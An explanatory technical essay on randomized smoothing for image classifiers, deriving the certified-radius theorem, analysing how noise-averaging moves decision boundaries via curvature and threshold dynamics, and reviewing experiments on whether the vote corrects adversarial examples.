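# Why averaging predictions over noise corrects some errors near decision boundaries, and where it fails

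## What is a noise-averaging classifier, and what is it said to correct?

Randomized smoothing is a method of making an image classifier harder to fool. A program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, labels every copy, and returns the most common label. Researchers have published versions of the method since 2017, mostly as a defence against people who tamper with images to make a neural network mislabel them. Most defences against such tampering later failed. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts randomized smoothing among three classes of defence that have proved resilient, along with adversarial training (training the network on tampered images) and formal verification (checking the network's output by mathematical proof).

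A common explanation for why a vote over noisy copies of an input helps is that it averages the classifier's behaviour over the input's neighbourhood, and so corrects predictions for inputs just on the wrong side of a badly placed boundary. Testing this explanation requires some geometry, a definition and one theorem.

### Regions, boundaries and adversarial examples

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten categories, has 3,072 colour values, so it is a single point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier assigns a label to every point in that space, including points that don't look like a photograph of anything. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) therefore describe a classifier as dividing the space into class regions, one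 for each label. The decision boundary is the surface where the predicted label changes. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly, which are those that fall inside the region of their true label.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that the classifier mislabels it. The change moves the input across a decision boundary, and the distance it moves can be very short. The usual measure is the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the colour values, with those values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, show one such error 0.159 from a CIFAR-10 image and another 0.189 from an image in ImageNet, a much larger collection of bigger photographs. Spread evenly over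 the 3,072 values of the CIFAR-10 image, a distance of 0.159 changes each value by less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

High accuracy on clean images doesn't rule out this weakness. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017), the undefended network labelled 92% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but fewer than 10% under a strong attack.

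### The vote

Call the ordinary classifier f, the base classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define from it a smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the label c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here ε is a list of random numbers, one for each colour value, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The probability P(f(x + ε) = c) is the vote share of label c, and p_A is the vote share of the winning label. Equivalently, g returns the label whose region under f contains the most of a Gaussian cloud centred on x. The label f gives to x itself has no weight in the vote, since x is one point in a continuous cloud, so g can disagree with f.

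Ford and colleagues point out that in n dimensions, nearly all the noisy copies lie at a distance of about σ√n from the original. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.25, that is about 14, nearly ninety times the length of the 0.159 push. Cohen and colleagues suggest that such large random perturbations "drown out" the small adversarial one. The metaphor is helpful but exaggerates the mismatch, because the noise is spread over thousands of directions. Along any single direction, including the one the attacker chose, its standard deviation is only 0.25. The relevant comparison is therefore between 0.159 and 0.25, and the theorem below depends on their ratio.

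Noise-averaging classifiers differ in how they add noise and combine predictions. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) distinguishes a hard vote, in which each noisy copy counts fully for its top label, from a soft one, which averages the scores that f assigns to all the labels. Cohen and colleagues use the hard vote. Earlier, in 2017, Cao and Gong sampled their copies uniformly from a small cube around the input, while Liu and colleagues added noise inside the network, before each convolution layer, and summed the output probabilities. Neither 2017 proposal included a proof that the method would work.

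A network trained only on clean photographs may misclassify very noisy ones so often that the vote is worthless. The standard remedy is noise augmentation, which means training f on images with Gaussian noise added. Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, write that any non-trivial performance of g depends crucially on this training. They also show that no benefit from it can be expected without stronger assumptions about how the data are distributed.

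### Estimating the vote by sampling

Nobody can compute a neural network's vote shares exactly, so a program estimates g by drawing samples. Cohen and colleagues give two procedures.

PREDICT returns only a label. It draws n noisy copies of x, runs each through f and counts the labels. It then takes the two largest counts and computes the probability of a gap at least that large if the two labels were equally likely. If this probability is no greater than α, a threshold fixed in advance, PREDICT returns the leading label. Otherwise it abstains, meaning it returns no label. For example, suppose α = 0.001 and the votes from 100 copies are divided between only two labels. A gap at least as large as 60 to 40 would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so PREDICT abstains on that split. It returns the leading label on a split of 70 to 30, because a gap at least that large would occur less than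 once in ten thousand times.

With this rule, the chance of returning a label other than g(x) is at most α. This bound covers only sampling error. If g is wrong at x, PREDICT will reliably return the wrong label even when it works as intended.

CERTIFY also returns a certified radius, a distance around x within which the label of g provably does not change. To estimate the vote share reliably, it works in two rounds. It first uses a small batch of noisy copies (100 in the 2019 experiments) to pick the likely winner. It then estimates that label's share from a fresh batch of 100,000 copies and computes a lower confidence bound, which the true share exceeds with probability at least 1 − α. The second batch is needed because a label chosen for doing well in one batch tends to have a higher share in that batch than its true share. If the bound is above one half, CERTIFY returns the label and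 a radius; otherwise it abstains.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, a small share of the copies not sampled could receive a different one. At α = 0.001, the largest possible radius is therefore about 3.8σ, or 0.95 when σ = 0.25.

### The certificate and why it holds

With two classes, the theorem of Cohen and colleagues is short. If the winning label has vote share p_A > ½ at x, then g returns the same label at every input closer to x than

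R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so that Φ⁻¹(p_A) is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction p_A of a bell curve lies. (With more classes and a runner-up share p_B, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). CERTIFY simply takes 1 − p_A as a safe upper bound on p_B, which brings back the two-class formula.)

For a fixed displacement δ, the label at x + δ is still A if more than half of the cloud centred there falls in region A. The only thing known about f is that region A holds a fraction p_A of the cloud centred on x. The proof therefore finds, among all classifiers with this property, the one whose region A holds the least of the shifted cloud. If A still has a majority for that classifier, it has a majority for all of them, including f.

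Finding this worst classifier is like spending a budget. Region A must contain p_A of the old cloud and should contain as little as possible of the new one, so the points to put in it are those where the new cloud is thin relative to the old. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, the ratio of new density to old at a point z is exp(aδᵀz + b), with a = 1/σ² and b a constant. The ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ and stays the same in every direction at right angles to it. The cheapest points are therefore those furthest back, against the direction of the shift. Fill region A from there until it contains p_A of the old cloud, then stop. Its edge is a flat plane perpendicular to δ. (Cohen and colleagues make this step rigorous with a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to tell two distributions apart.)

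The rest is arithmetic in one dimension. The plane lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) in front of x. Moving the cloud by δ brings its centre nearer to the plane by the length of δ, written ‖δ‖, and leaves label A with a vote share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), as the theorem states. The argument holds regardless of the architecture of f, the smoothness of its boundary or the number of dimensions.

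If σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, then R is about 0.32, because Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. An attacker could change a single colour value by 82 steps out of 255, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about one and a half steps each, and stay within this radius. Both adversarial errors that Ford and colleagues show are well within that distance, but they come from other networks and only give a sense of scale. With the same σ, the radius grows with the vote share, from 0.06 at a share of 0.6 to 0.58 at 0.99.

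The proof requires every noisy copy to be counted. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) considers systems that discard some copies before the vote, for instance those on which the network is unsure. If a system discards nine copies in ten and one label takes 90% of the rest, the reported share is 0.9, but the copies that were both kept and given that label may make up only 0.09 of all the noisy copies. The theorem applies to the second figure. In the paper's one-dimensional example, using the share among kept copies gives a radius of 0.19 around a point that is only 0.1 from a change of label. Including the discarded copies in the denominator gives the correct radius of 0.1.

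### Reading the certificate as a guarantee of correction

Suppose g labels a clean image x correctly and R is 0.32. An attacker finds an altered image x′, at distance 0.159, that f gets wrong. By the theorem, g still labels x′ correctly, without anyone having to notice the tampering or recover the original. The formula for the shifted cloud shows that at least 74% of the noisy copies of x′ receive the right label. The classifier g also labels every other input within 0.32 of x correctly, however many of them fool f. In this sense the certificate guarantees correction, and the guarantee is strong because it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. This assumes that x′ has the same true label as x, which is hard to dispute for changes this small.

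The theorem guarantees a correct label at x′ only if g labels x correctly. If g is wrong at x, the theorem still applies, and every input within R gets the same wrong label. Someone who has only x′ can't use the certificate to tell whether g's label is correct, because a large radius means only that the label is stable around x′. Cohen and colleagues therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that g labels correctly with a radius of at least r. On ImageNet in 2019 they reached 49% at r = 0.5.

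The theorem guarantees that the right label keeps a majority within the ball of radius R, but near the edge that majority may be very thin. A program that samples the vote will then often abstain, and Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker could cause this on purpose.

More importantly for the explanation under test, R does not measure how many errors the vote corrects. The guarantee can hold because g changes f's label at many points inside the ball, or because f made no errors there. The worst-case classifier in the proof is an example of the second case. Its boundary is flat, and averaging does not move a flat boundary, so g agrees with f everywhere and corrects nothing. At the other extreme, Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional f that gives one label on a short interval and the other label everywhere else. The smoothed version returns the outer label at every point, so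 it changes f's label on the whole interval. Yet the radius that the theorem certifies at the middle of the interval can be arbitrarily close to zero.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Writers on noise averaging have tended to combine three claims, any one of which could be true while the others were false: that averaging corrects errors on inputs an attacker has displaced, that it raises clean accuracy by fixing ordinary errors near boundaries, and that it works because the vote is an ensemble. Cao and Gong's paper is an early example. They took one handwritten digit, a zero, made adversarial versions of it aimed at each of the other nine digits, and labelled 10,000 random points around each version. For most versions, the majority label was zero. They concluded that adversarial examples lie close to the boundary and that "ensembling" the information around one can recover its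 label. They also reported that their method did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

The claim that averaging repairs errors concerns inputs chosen because the base classifier f fails on them. The evidence for it is cases where f is wrong and the noise-averaging classifier g is right. The attacks must target g as well as f, because an attacker who knows about the vote can push inputs further past the boundary. The certificate proves part of the claim, for images that g classifies correctly before the attack and whose certified radius is large enough. It doesn't show how much of the protection comes from the vote and how much comes from noise augmentation having already made f more robust.

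Clean accuracy is measured on images that no one has tampered with. The vote may correct the label of an image on the wrong side of a boundary, but it may also make a correct label wrong, so the test is to run the same f with and without the vote on the same images and compare accuracy. Cao and Gong's result does not count as a gain, because they chose the largest cube size at which accuracy on a validation set did not fall. Qin and Vucinic (2018) do report a gain in *Noisy Computations during Inference*. For one recurrent network, which read digits as sequences of pen strokes, noisy inference with voting was 0.5% more accurate than noiseless inference. But their noise acted inside the network rather than on the input, and the result combined voting with noise-injected training, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from the vote. NIST lists decreased accuracy as a limitation of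 randomized smoothing.

Calling the vote an ensemble is a claim about why it corrects errors, and g's accuracy alone cannot establish that claim. In machine learning, an ensemble usually combines the predictions of several models in the hope that they make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues argue that a network with random noise in it amounts to an infinite number of slightly different models, so averaging over the noise gives an ensemble from a single trained network. That is a reasonable description, but the members may not err independently enough for the averaging to help, since they all share one set of weights. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) averages over models and over noise in separate steps. It combines the outputs of several trained networks into one base classifier, which increases p_A, and then takes the vote over noisy copies.

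Liu and colleagues' own experiments also count against the simple version of the claim. They took a network trained without noise, added the noise only at test time, and averaged the outputs as before. This system was also an ensemble of infinitely many noisy models, but its accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images was about 20%.

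## When does averaging over noise change a prediction?

The vote can correct an error only where the smoothed classifier g disagrees with the base classifier f. The shapes of f's class regions determine where that happens, because g depends on f only through these regions. For a few simple shapes, we can calculate exactly where g and f disagree. These cases show that the vote can leave an error uncorrected no matter how close it is to a boundary.

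### A flat boundary stays where it is

Take a classifier with two labels and a flat boundary, so that f(x) is the sign of vᵀx + b for some fixed vector v and number b. Let s be the distance from x to the boundary, counted as positive on the side labelled A and negative on the other. Noise that slides a copy parallel to the boundary doesn't affect its label. Only the component at right angles matters, and that component is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. The vote share of A is therefore

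Φ(s/σ)

This exceeds one half exactly when s is positive, which is exactly when f labels x as A. Cohen and colleagues prove that for a linear two-class f, g equals f at every point and for every σ. They also show that the certified radius at x is then the true distance to the boundary. Averaging scores instead of hard votes doesn't change the prediction either if the score is a logistic function of vᵀx + b, because the noise shifts vᵀx + b up and down symmetrically.

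So both f and g misclassify an input 0.001 past a flat boundary. Adding more noise doesn't fix this and only brings the vote share closer to one half, which matters when a program estimates the vote by sampling. At σ = 0.25, the leading label for an input 0.01 from a flat boundary gets about 0.516 of the vote. With α = 0.001, PREDICT needs more than 10,000 noisy copies to have an even chance of returning any label there. With fewer copies it usually abstains, and it replaces as many correct answers as errors with abstentions at that distance from the boundary.

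### Error pockets: a slab and a ball

In the usual explanation, by contrast, the input lies in an error pocket, a small region that f labels wrongly inside a larger region that it labels correctly. Most of the noisy copies fall outside the pocket and outvote the rest. Whether this happens depends on the pocket's size, and even more on its shape.

Start with a slab: a wrongly labelled layer of width w between two parallel planes, with the correct label on both sides. Again only one component of the noise matters. The best place for the wrong label is the middle of the slab, where its vote share is 2Φ(w/2σ) − 1. Setting this equal to one half gives w/2σ = 0.674, so the slab disappears from g once

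σ > w/1.35

The threshold does not depend on the number of dimensions. In an appendix to *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) derive the same threshold for an interval on a line. As σ increases, the slab in g shrinks slowly at first and then disappears rather suddenly. It still has about 93% of its original width at σ = 0.5w, but it has a little under half at 0.7w and is gone at 0.75w.

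Now suppose that the pocket is a ball of radius r in d dimensions. The wrong label again does best at the centre. A copy stays inside the ball if its distance from the centre is at most r, and the squared length of the noise, divided by σ², follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom (the distribution of a sum of d squared standard normal variables). The ball therefore disappears once

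σ > r/√m_d

where m_d is the median of that distribution, roughly d − ⅔. For a ball of radius 1, the threshold is about 0.65 in 3 dimensions and 0.14 in 50, which agrees with the values that Mohapatra and colleagues computed. Their general theorem gives a simpler but looser bound of r√(2/d) for two labels, or 0.2 in 50 dimensions.

In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, averaging removes a ball of radius 1 at σ = 0.018. It doesn't remove a slab of the same thickness, 2, until σ reaches 1.48, about 80 times as much noise. This is because the noise pushes each copy along all 3,072 perpendicular directions at once, and all of them lead out of the ball but only one leads out of the slab.

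A pocket can also have an intermediate shape, round with radius r in k directions and unlimited in the others, much as a long pipe is bounded in two directions out of three. The threshold for such a pocket is r divided by the square root of the chi-square median for k degrees of freedom. The slab is the case k = 1, with r equal to half its width.

| Directions in which the pocket is bounded | Noise level that removes a pocket of radius 1 | Largest radius that σ = 0.25 removes |
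|---|---|---|
| 1 (slab) | 1.48 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 1.8 |
| 3,072 (ball in CIFAR-10's space) | 0.018 | 13.9 |

Real pockets won't be perfect slabs or balls, but with two labels these shapes still give bounds. If one region lies inside another, every noisy copy that lands in the inner region also lands in the outer one, so the inner region's vote share is never higher. At σ = 0.25, any pocket that fits inside a slab of width 0.33 or a ball of radius 13.8 therefore disappears, whatever its shape. A pocket that contains a ball of radius 14 survives, at least near the ball's centre. With more than two labels, a wrong label can win with less than half of the vote, so a pocket that touches several classes may need more noise to disappear.

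The ball calculation also applies to regions that f labels correctly. All images with colour values from 0 to 1 fit inside a ball of radius √d/2, which is 27.7 for CIFAR-10. If a label's region lies wholly inside that ball, then by the formula a noise level just above 0.5 leaves that label without a majority anywhere, whatever the number of dimensions. (Mohapatra and colleagues give 0.708, from a looser bound.) For g to give a label a majority at such noise levels, f's region for that label must extend well beyond the set of valid images.

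### A curved boundary moves

Many errors near a boundary lie just inside a large region of another class, rather than in a closed pocket. If that region's boundary is curved, averaging moves it, and for small σ a simple rule gives the distance.

Pick a point on the boundary of region A and turn the coordinates so that A lies below the boundary, which is level at that point. A smooth surface can bend by a different amount in each of the d − 1 sideways directions. With suitably chosen axes, its height near the point is approximately

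−½(κ₁X₁² + … + κ_{d−1}X_{d−1}²)

The X's are the sideways distances and the κ's are the principal curvatures. Each κ is one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the surface in that direction. It is positive where A bulges outwards and negative where A curves inwards.

Now centre the noise at a depth z below the boundary point. A copy moves sideways by X₁, X₂ and so on, and vertically by e. It lands in A if e is less than z minus the amount by which the surface has dropped at that sideways position. Given the sideways moves, the chance of this is

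Φ((z − ½Σκᵢ Xᵢ²)/σ)

For a small argument a, Φ(a) is about ½ + a/√(2π). Each Xᵢ² averages σ², so the vote share of A at depth z is about

½ + (z − (σ²/2)H)/(σ√(2π)), where H = κ₁ + … + κ_{d−1}

It equals one half at z = (σ²/2)H, so the boundary of g lies inside A at a depth of half the noise variance times the sum of the principal curvatures. Averaging therefore shrinks A where its boundary bulges outwards and expands it where the boundary curves inwards.

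Fuchs and Laux (2022), in *Strong convergence of the thresholding scheme for the mean curvature flow*, prove that if A is bounded and its boundary is smooth enough, then for sufficiently small noise the rule holds everywhere on the boundary, with an error of at most a constant times σ⁴.

We can check the rule on a ball of radius 1 in 50 dimensions, whose surface has 49 principal curvatures, all equal to 1. At σ = 0.05, the rule gives a shift of 0.00125 × 49, or about 0.06. Solving for the point where the vote is tied gives a shift of 0.063.

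Only the sum of the curvatures matters, so bends in opposite directions cancel. To this order, averaging doesn't move a saddle that curves up in half of its directions and down equally in the other half, even if every bend is sharp. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) defines curvature differently, by fitting the largest possible ball inside one of the regions at each boundary point and taking the worst case over the whole boundary. This measure is useful for bounding how a classifier responds to noise, but it can be high even when averaging leaves the boundary in place.

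Suppose x lies a distance s inside a region with the wrong label. By the rule, for small noise, g corrects x if (σ²/2)H is greater than s, where H is the summed curvature of the wrong region at the boundary point nearest x. The wrong region therefore has to bulge towards the correct one at that point. If it is flat there, averaging changes nothing, and if it is hollowed, g extends the error to inputs that f had labelled correctly.

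Nothing in the derivation refers to the true label. Exchange the labels "right" and "wrong" in any of the examples above and the arithmetic is the same. Averaging deletes a thin layer of correct predictions as readily as a thin layer of errors, and it wears away a correct region that bulges into a wrong one. The cost can be large even when the shift looks small. In the 50-dimensional example, the ball's radius falls by only 6%, but almost all of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface, and the smaller ball has lost 96% of it. If f was right inside the ball and wrong outside, g is now wrong on nearly everything f had right there. (How much accuracy real classes lose in this way is a matter for a later section.)

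So the curvature rule supports the claim that averaging repairs errors only if wrong regions tend to bulge into correct ones more than the reverse. We would have to measure trained networks to know whether they do. Heat-diffusion measurements in *Heating up decision boundaries* (2021) suggest that networks' boundaries are not locally flat, but the claim also depends on which way the boundaries bend.

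In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) give an example in which averaging favors the original label. Using ResNet-50, a widely used image network, they found an adversarial example on f's boundary close to a photograph, then continued in the same direction. Under g, the original label kept its majority for a further distance of about 4.0. They explain such shifts with a different approximation, taken from reliability engineering, which agrees with the curvature rule on direction: the boundary of g moves in where a region is convex, out where it is concave, and not at all where it is flat. The example uses a single photograph, so it doesn't show how often the original label gains.

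### The same calculation in the physics of heat

Let u be the vote share of label A at each point of the space. Without noise, u is 1 inside region A and 0 outside. As the noise level σ grows, u changes exactly as temperature does when heat spreads from a hot region into cold surroundings, with σ²/2 as the time. The boundary of the averaged classifier g is the surface where u equals one half.

Averaging over noise can change the prediction at a point that the other class surrounds on most sides. This happens in a corner or bump of a class's region, and also in a dent, where the surrounding class fills in. Along a flat boundary, noise crosses equally in both directions, so the boundary doesn't move. In a thin layer, noise crosses both faces, and with enough noise the average score for the layer's class falls below one half even in the middle.

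In 1992 Merriman, Bence and Osher turned this into a method for computing how surfaces evolve, now often called threshold dynamics. Each round lets heat spread from the region for a short time, then takes the points where the temperature is at least one half as the new region, as described in *The iterative convolution-thresholding method (ICTM) for image segmentation* (2019). With two labels, replacing f by g is one round of this method. As the time step shrinks, repeated rounds approach motion by mean curvature, in which each piece of the surface moves at a speed proportional to its summed curvature. *Convergence of Diffusion Generated Motion to Motion by Mean Curvature* (Swartz and Yip, 2017) gives one of several proofs.

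Salvador and Esedoğlu (2018) describe a version for many regions in *A simplified threshold dynamics algorithm for isotropic surface energies*. When it treats all pairs of regions alike, it assigns each point to the region with the most heat there, which is the one with the largest vote share, so the match with g also holds for more than two labels. Under repeated small rounds, the angles at a corner where three regions meet settle at 120 degrees each, so a class that reaches such a corner as a narrow wedge loses area there to its neighbours.

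The connection supplies a fact that holds for any amount of noise. Salvador and Esedoğlu report a theorem that, in the two-region case, a round of the method never increases the volume of points outside the region, with each point weighted by the chance that its noisy copy lands inside. For short steps, this weighted volume is proportional to the area of the boundary, and Laux and Otto (2019), in *The thresholding scheme for mean curvature flow and de Giorgi's ideas*, use it to describe each round as a compromise between reducing that area and staying close to the old region. For a classifier, this means that, over the whole space, g gives a point and its noisy copy the same label at least as often as f does. This agreement comes with a simpler boundary, which is more accurate only if the true boundary is simple too.

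The analogy with motion by mean curvature is limited because g takes one large step where the mathematical theory takes many small ones. The difference is small for the ball. Motion by mean curvature shrinks a ball of radius r to a radius of √(r² − (d − 1)σ²), which is zero at σ = 0.143 when r = 1 and d = 50, and the single step removes the same ball at σ = 0.142. But motion by mean curvature never changes the slab, because both of its faces are flat, while one large step with σ above w/1.35 removes it.

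### How local is the average?

Hardly any of the noisy copies used in the vote land close to x. The squared distance from x to a copy is a sum of d terms that each average σ², so the copies lie about σ√d away, or 14 for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. The standard deviation of this distance is only about 0.7σ, whatever the number of dimensions, so 99% of the CIFAR-10 copies land between 13.4 and 14.3 from x. For comparison, the longest diagonal of the space of valid CIFAR-10 images is 55. Cohen and colleagues note that the Gaussian "places almost no mass near its mode x", and that noisy images hardly overlap with natural ones once σ is moderately high.

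The predictions of f within a distance of 5 from x therefore have practically no direct weight in the vote. Those within 0.159, the distance of the CIFAR-10 error that Ford and colleagues show, have even less.

Along any single direction, though, the noise has a spread of only 0.25. The shape of the boundary determines which of the two distances matters. If the label depends on one direction, as with a flat boundary or a slab, the average covers only a short range along that direction, and the noise can carry copies out of a pocket 0.3 wide. If the boundary bends slightly in thousands of directions, the average depends on the combined effect of those bends at a distance of 14.

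Small curvatures in many directions can add up to a large shift. Under the rule, moving a boundary by 0.159 at σ = 0.25 requires a summed curvature of about 5.1. Shared equally among 3,071 directions, this is 0.0017 in each, the curvature of a circle of radius 600. Within a distance of 1 from the boundary point, a two-dimensional plot of such a curve would depart from a straight line by less than 0.001, which is too little to see. A boundary can therefore look flat in every plotted slice and still move far enough under averaging to correct an adversarial example, or to create an error of the same depth.

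For images, this changes what it means to explain a correction by local averaging. If g corrects an image x just past the boundary, the correction comes from the labels f gives to very noisy images far from x. Those labels depend on how f learned to treat noise, and may differ from the labels f gives to clean images near x.

### Where the small-noise rule stops applying

The derivation approximated the boundary by a simple curved surface and assumed that the copies stay where this approximation is accurate. Since copies travel σ√d, "small noise" means that σ√d is small compared with the distance over which the boundary keeps its shape, which for a ball is the radius. In 50 dimensions with radius 1, the rule gives a shift of 0.25 at σ = 0.1, compared with a true shift of 0.29. Just above σ = 0.142, the rule gives a shift of 0.5, which would leave a ball of half the original radius, but averaging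 has actually eliminated the ball.

The rule also fails when the noise can reach a second sheet of the boundary, even if both sheets are perfectly smooth. For the slab, the summed curvature is zero, so the rule predicts that the boundary doesn't move at any σ. That is a good approximation when σ is well below the slab's width w, but it is entirely wrong at σ = 0.75w. Here σ should be compared with the width because only noise across the slab matters.

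Sharp creases are a problem at every noise level. Suppose region A ends in a right-angled edge, and take a point inside A at distance a from each of the two faces. The vote share of A there is Φ(a/σ)², which equals one half at a = 0.545σ. The edge therefore retreats by 0.77σ along the line that bisects the angle. This shift is proportional to σ rather than σ², so for small noise it is much larger than the shift of any smooth bend. Mohapatra and colleagues prove the same proportionality for the tip of a cone. Many image networks, including ResNet-50, have boundaries made of flat pieces that meet at creases, because their basic units return either zero or their input unchanged. The rule can hold only approximately on such a boundary, when the noise spans so many small creases that together they act like a smooth curve.

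To use the rule with confidence for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, we would need to know that the boundary keeps a simple shape out to a distance of about 14 from the image. We can't establish that by measuring curvature only near the image. The direct method is to draw noisy copies of inputs that f gets wrong and inputs that it gets right, and count the labels f gives the copies.

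## Does averaging repair adversarial examples that lie just past the boundary?

The simplest test is to add the vote to a network that was trained without noise. If the vote then corrects an adversarial example, training with noise can't be the reason. Cao and Gong ran such a test in 2017. Random Self-Ensemble, which Liu and colleagues proposed the same year, makes it harder to separate the effects of voting and noisy training because it also adds noise to the network during training.

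### A majority vote in a small cube

Cao and Gong found that most of 10,000 random points around an adversarial image of a zero were still labeled zero, so they built a classifier that takes a vote over 1,000 points from a cube around the input. Each pixel value of these points differs from the input's by at most r and stays between 0 and 1.

The cube must be large enough to reach the region of the true label from an adversarial example, but small enough not to extend into regions with wrong labels when it surrounds an ordinary image. Cao and Gong set r using 5,000 ordinary images held out of training. They increased r in steps of 0.01 and kept the last value at which the vote was at least as accurate as f alone. They wanted the largest such cube because an attacker then has to push an input further to win the vote. This gave r = 0.3 for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784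 grey values each, and r = 0.02 for CIFAR-10.

On the MNIST validation images, the vote was slightly more accurate than f at small values of r and less accurate when r exceeded about 0.3. At the chosen values of r, test accuracy was 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10, with or without the vote. The vote could not have improved MNIST accuracy much, since f mislabelled only about 60 of the 10,000 test digits.

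The experiment's main attack, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, searches for the smallest change to an image, measured by ℓ2 distance, that makes f return a label of the attacker's choice. From each dataset, Cao and Gong took 100 test images that f labelled correctly and ran the attack on every image once for each of the nine wrong labels. All 900 resulting adversarial examples per dataset fooled f. Under the vote, only 0.2% of the MNIST examples and 2.6% of the CIFAR-10 examples still received the attacker's label.

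Those two percentages overstate how well the vote works, because an example that misses its target label may still get another wrong one. A stricter measure counts the attack as successful on an image if the vote mislabels any of the image's nine adversarial versions. By that measure, the attack still succeeded on 19 of the 100 MNIST images and 16 of the 100 CIFAR-10 images. The vote therefore repairs most adversarial examples of this kind, without reducing clean accuracy or changing the network.

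### Attacks that go further

The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works, so its examples lie just past f's boundary. Other attacks overshoot, and the vote did much worse against them. Three of the attacks on CIFAR-10 tried to keep the largest change to any single colour value small. In the Carlini–Wagner version, this largest change averaged 0.007, and 2.7% of the examples fooled the vote. An attack that works in small repeated steps averaged 0.008, but 29% of its examples fooled the vote. A one-step attack used 0.024 and fooled the vote 50% of the time, although it had fooled f in only 72% of cases.

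The first two attacks changed the images by almost equal amounts, so the size of the change doesn't explain the gap between 2.7% and 29%. A likelier reason is that each repeated step was 1/256 long, about half of the whole change, so the last step could move an image well past the boundary.

Cao and Gong also pushed finished adversarial examples further past the boundary by lengthening each example's change in the same direction. On MNIST, a change 25% longer raised the attack's success rate to 50%, and doubling the change raised the rate to its peak of 64%. On CIFAR-10, the best attack of this kind needed a change 75% longer to succeed 50% of the time, and it reached 85% at 2.8 times the original length. With still longer changes, the success rate fell because the examples left the target label's region and entered another.

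The Carlini–Wagner attack has a confidence setting that moves examples farther past the boundary more efficiently, by continuing the search until the wrong label's score leads by a fixed margin. With a high enough setting, the vote failed to correct any of the examples. The changes to the images were about 70% larger than before on MNIST and 100% larger on CIFAR-10. A person could hardly recognize the original digit in some of the changed MNIST images, so the attack's true success rate on MNIST is somewhat below 100%.

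*Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) presents OptMargin, an attack designed to defeat the vote. OptMargin looks for a small change to an image that makes f misclassify both the altered image and 19 copies of it, each displaced by a fixed distance in a random direction at right angles to the others. If f is wrong at all 20 points, it is probably wrong at most of the points in between. The attack needs only these 20 points, while the vote in the paper's experiments used 100.

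They tested this vote on 100 images from each dataset, with the cube sizes that Cao and Gong had reported. Against ordinary minimum-distortion examples, it was right 95% of the time on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10. Against OptMargin, it was right 1% of the time on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. On a sample of 450 ImageNet pictures, accuracy was 64% against the ordinary attack and 16% against OptMargin. (On unaltered CIFAR-10 images the vote scored 93% and f alone 96%, so a cube size that costs nothing for one network may cost a little for another.)

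### How deep the correction reaches

The extra distance an attacker needs is an estimate of how far past f's boundary the vote still corrects errors. The table shows average ℓ2 distances from the original image, with pixel values from 0 to 1. In the rows for Cao and Gong, the attacker tries many confidence settings and one other attack, then keeps the closest example that fools the classifier being tested.

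| Experiment | Distance that fools f | Distance that fools the vote | Increase | Attacked images the vote still gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Gong, MNIST | 1.35 | 1.58 | 17% | 0% |
| Cao and Gong, CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.19 | about 70% | 0% |
| He and colleagues, MNIST | 2.05 | 4.42 | 116% | 1% |
| He and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 37% | 5% |

These are upper limits on the depth, since neither attack was sure to find the closest example that the vote misclassifies. He and colleagues placed their 19 copies further out than the points in the cube usually lie, which probably explains the large MNIST figure. On CIFAR-10, the two experiments agree fairly well. The correction stops, on average, no more than about 0.07 or 0.08 past the boundary of f.

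Noise drawn uniformly between −0.02 and 0.02 has a standard deviation of about 0.0115 in each coordinate, so a typical point in the CIFAR-10 cube is 0.64 from the centre. The correction reaches about an eighth of that distance, but a depth of 0.07 is six times the noise's standard deviation along any single direction. Averaging doesn't move a flat boundary, so where the vote corrects errors at such depths, the shape of the boundary must be responsible.

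The certificate can't explain these repairs either. For Gaussian noise of this width, even a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies would certify a radius of only 0.044, and the adversarial examples lie 0.11 or more from the original image. No theorem guarantees the repairs, which depend on how the boundary happens to curve near each example. An attacker can look for places where the curvature makes averaging less effective.

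A larger cube would correct adversarial examples farther past the boundary, but Cao and Gong had already chosen the largest one that didn't reduce validation accuracy. The amount of noise that f tolerates on ordinary images therefore limits how far past the boundary averaging can correct errors, and a network trained only on clean CIFAR-10 photographs tolerates very little noise.

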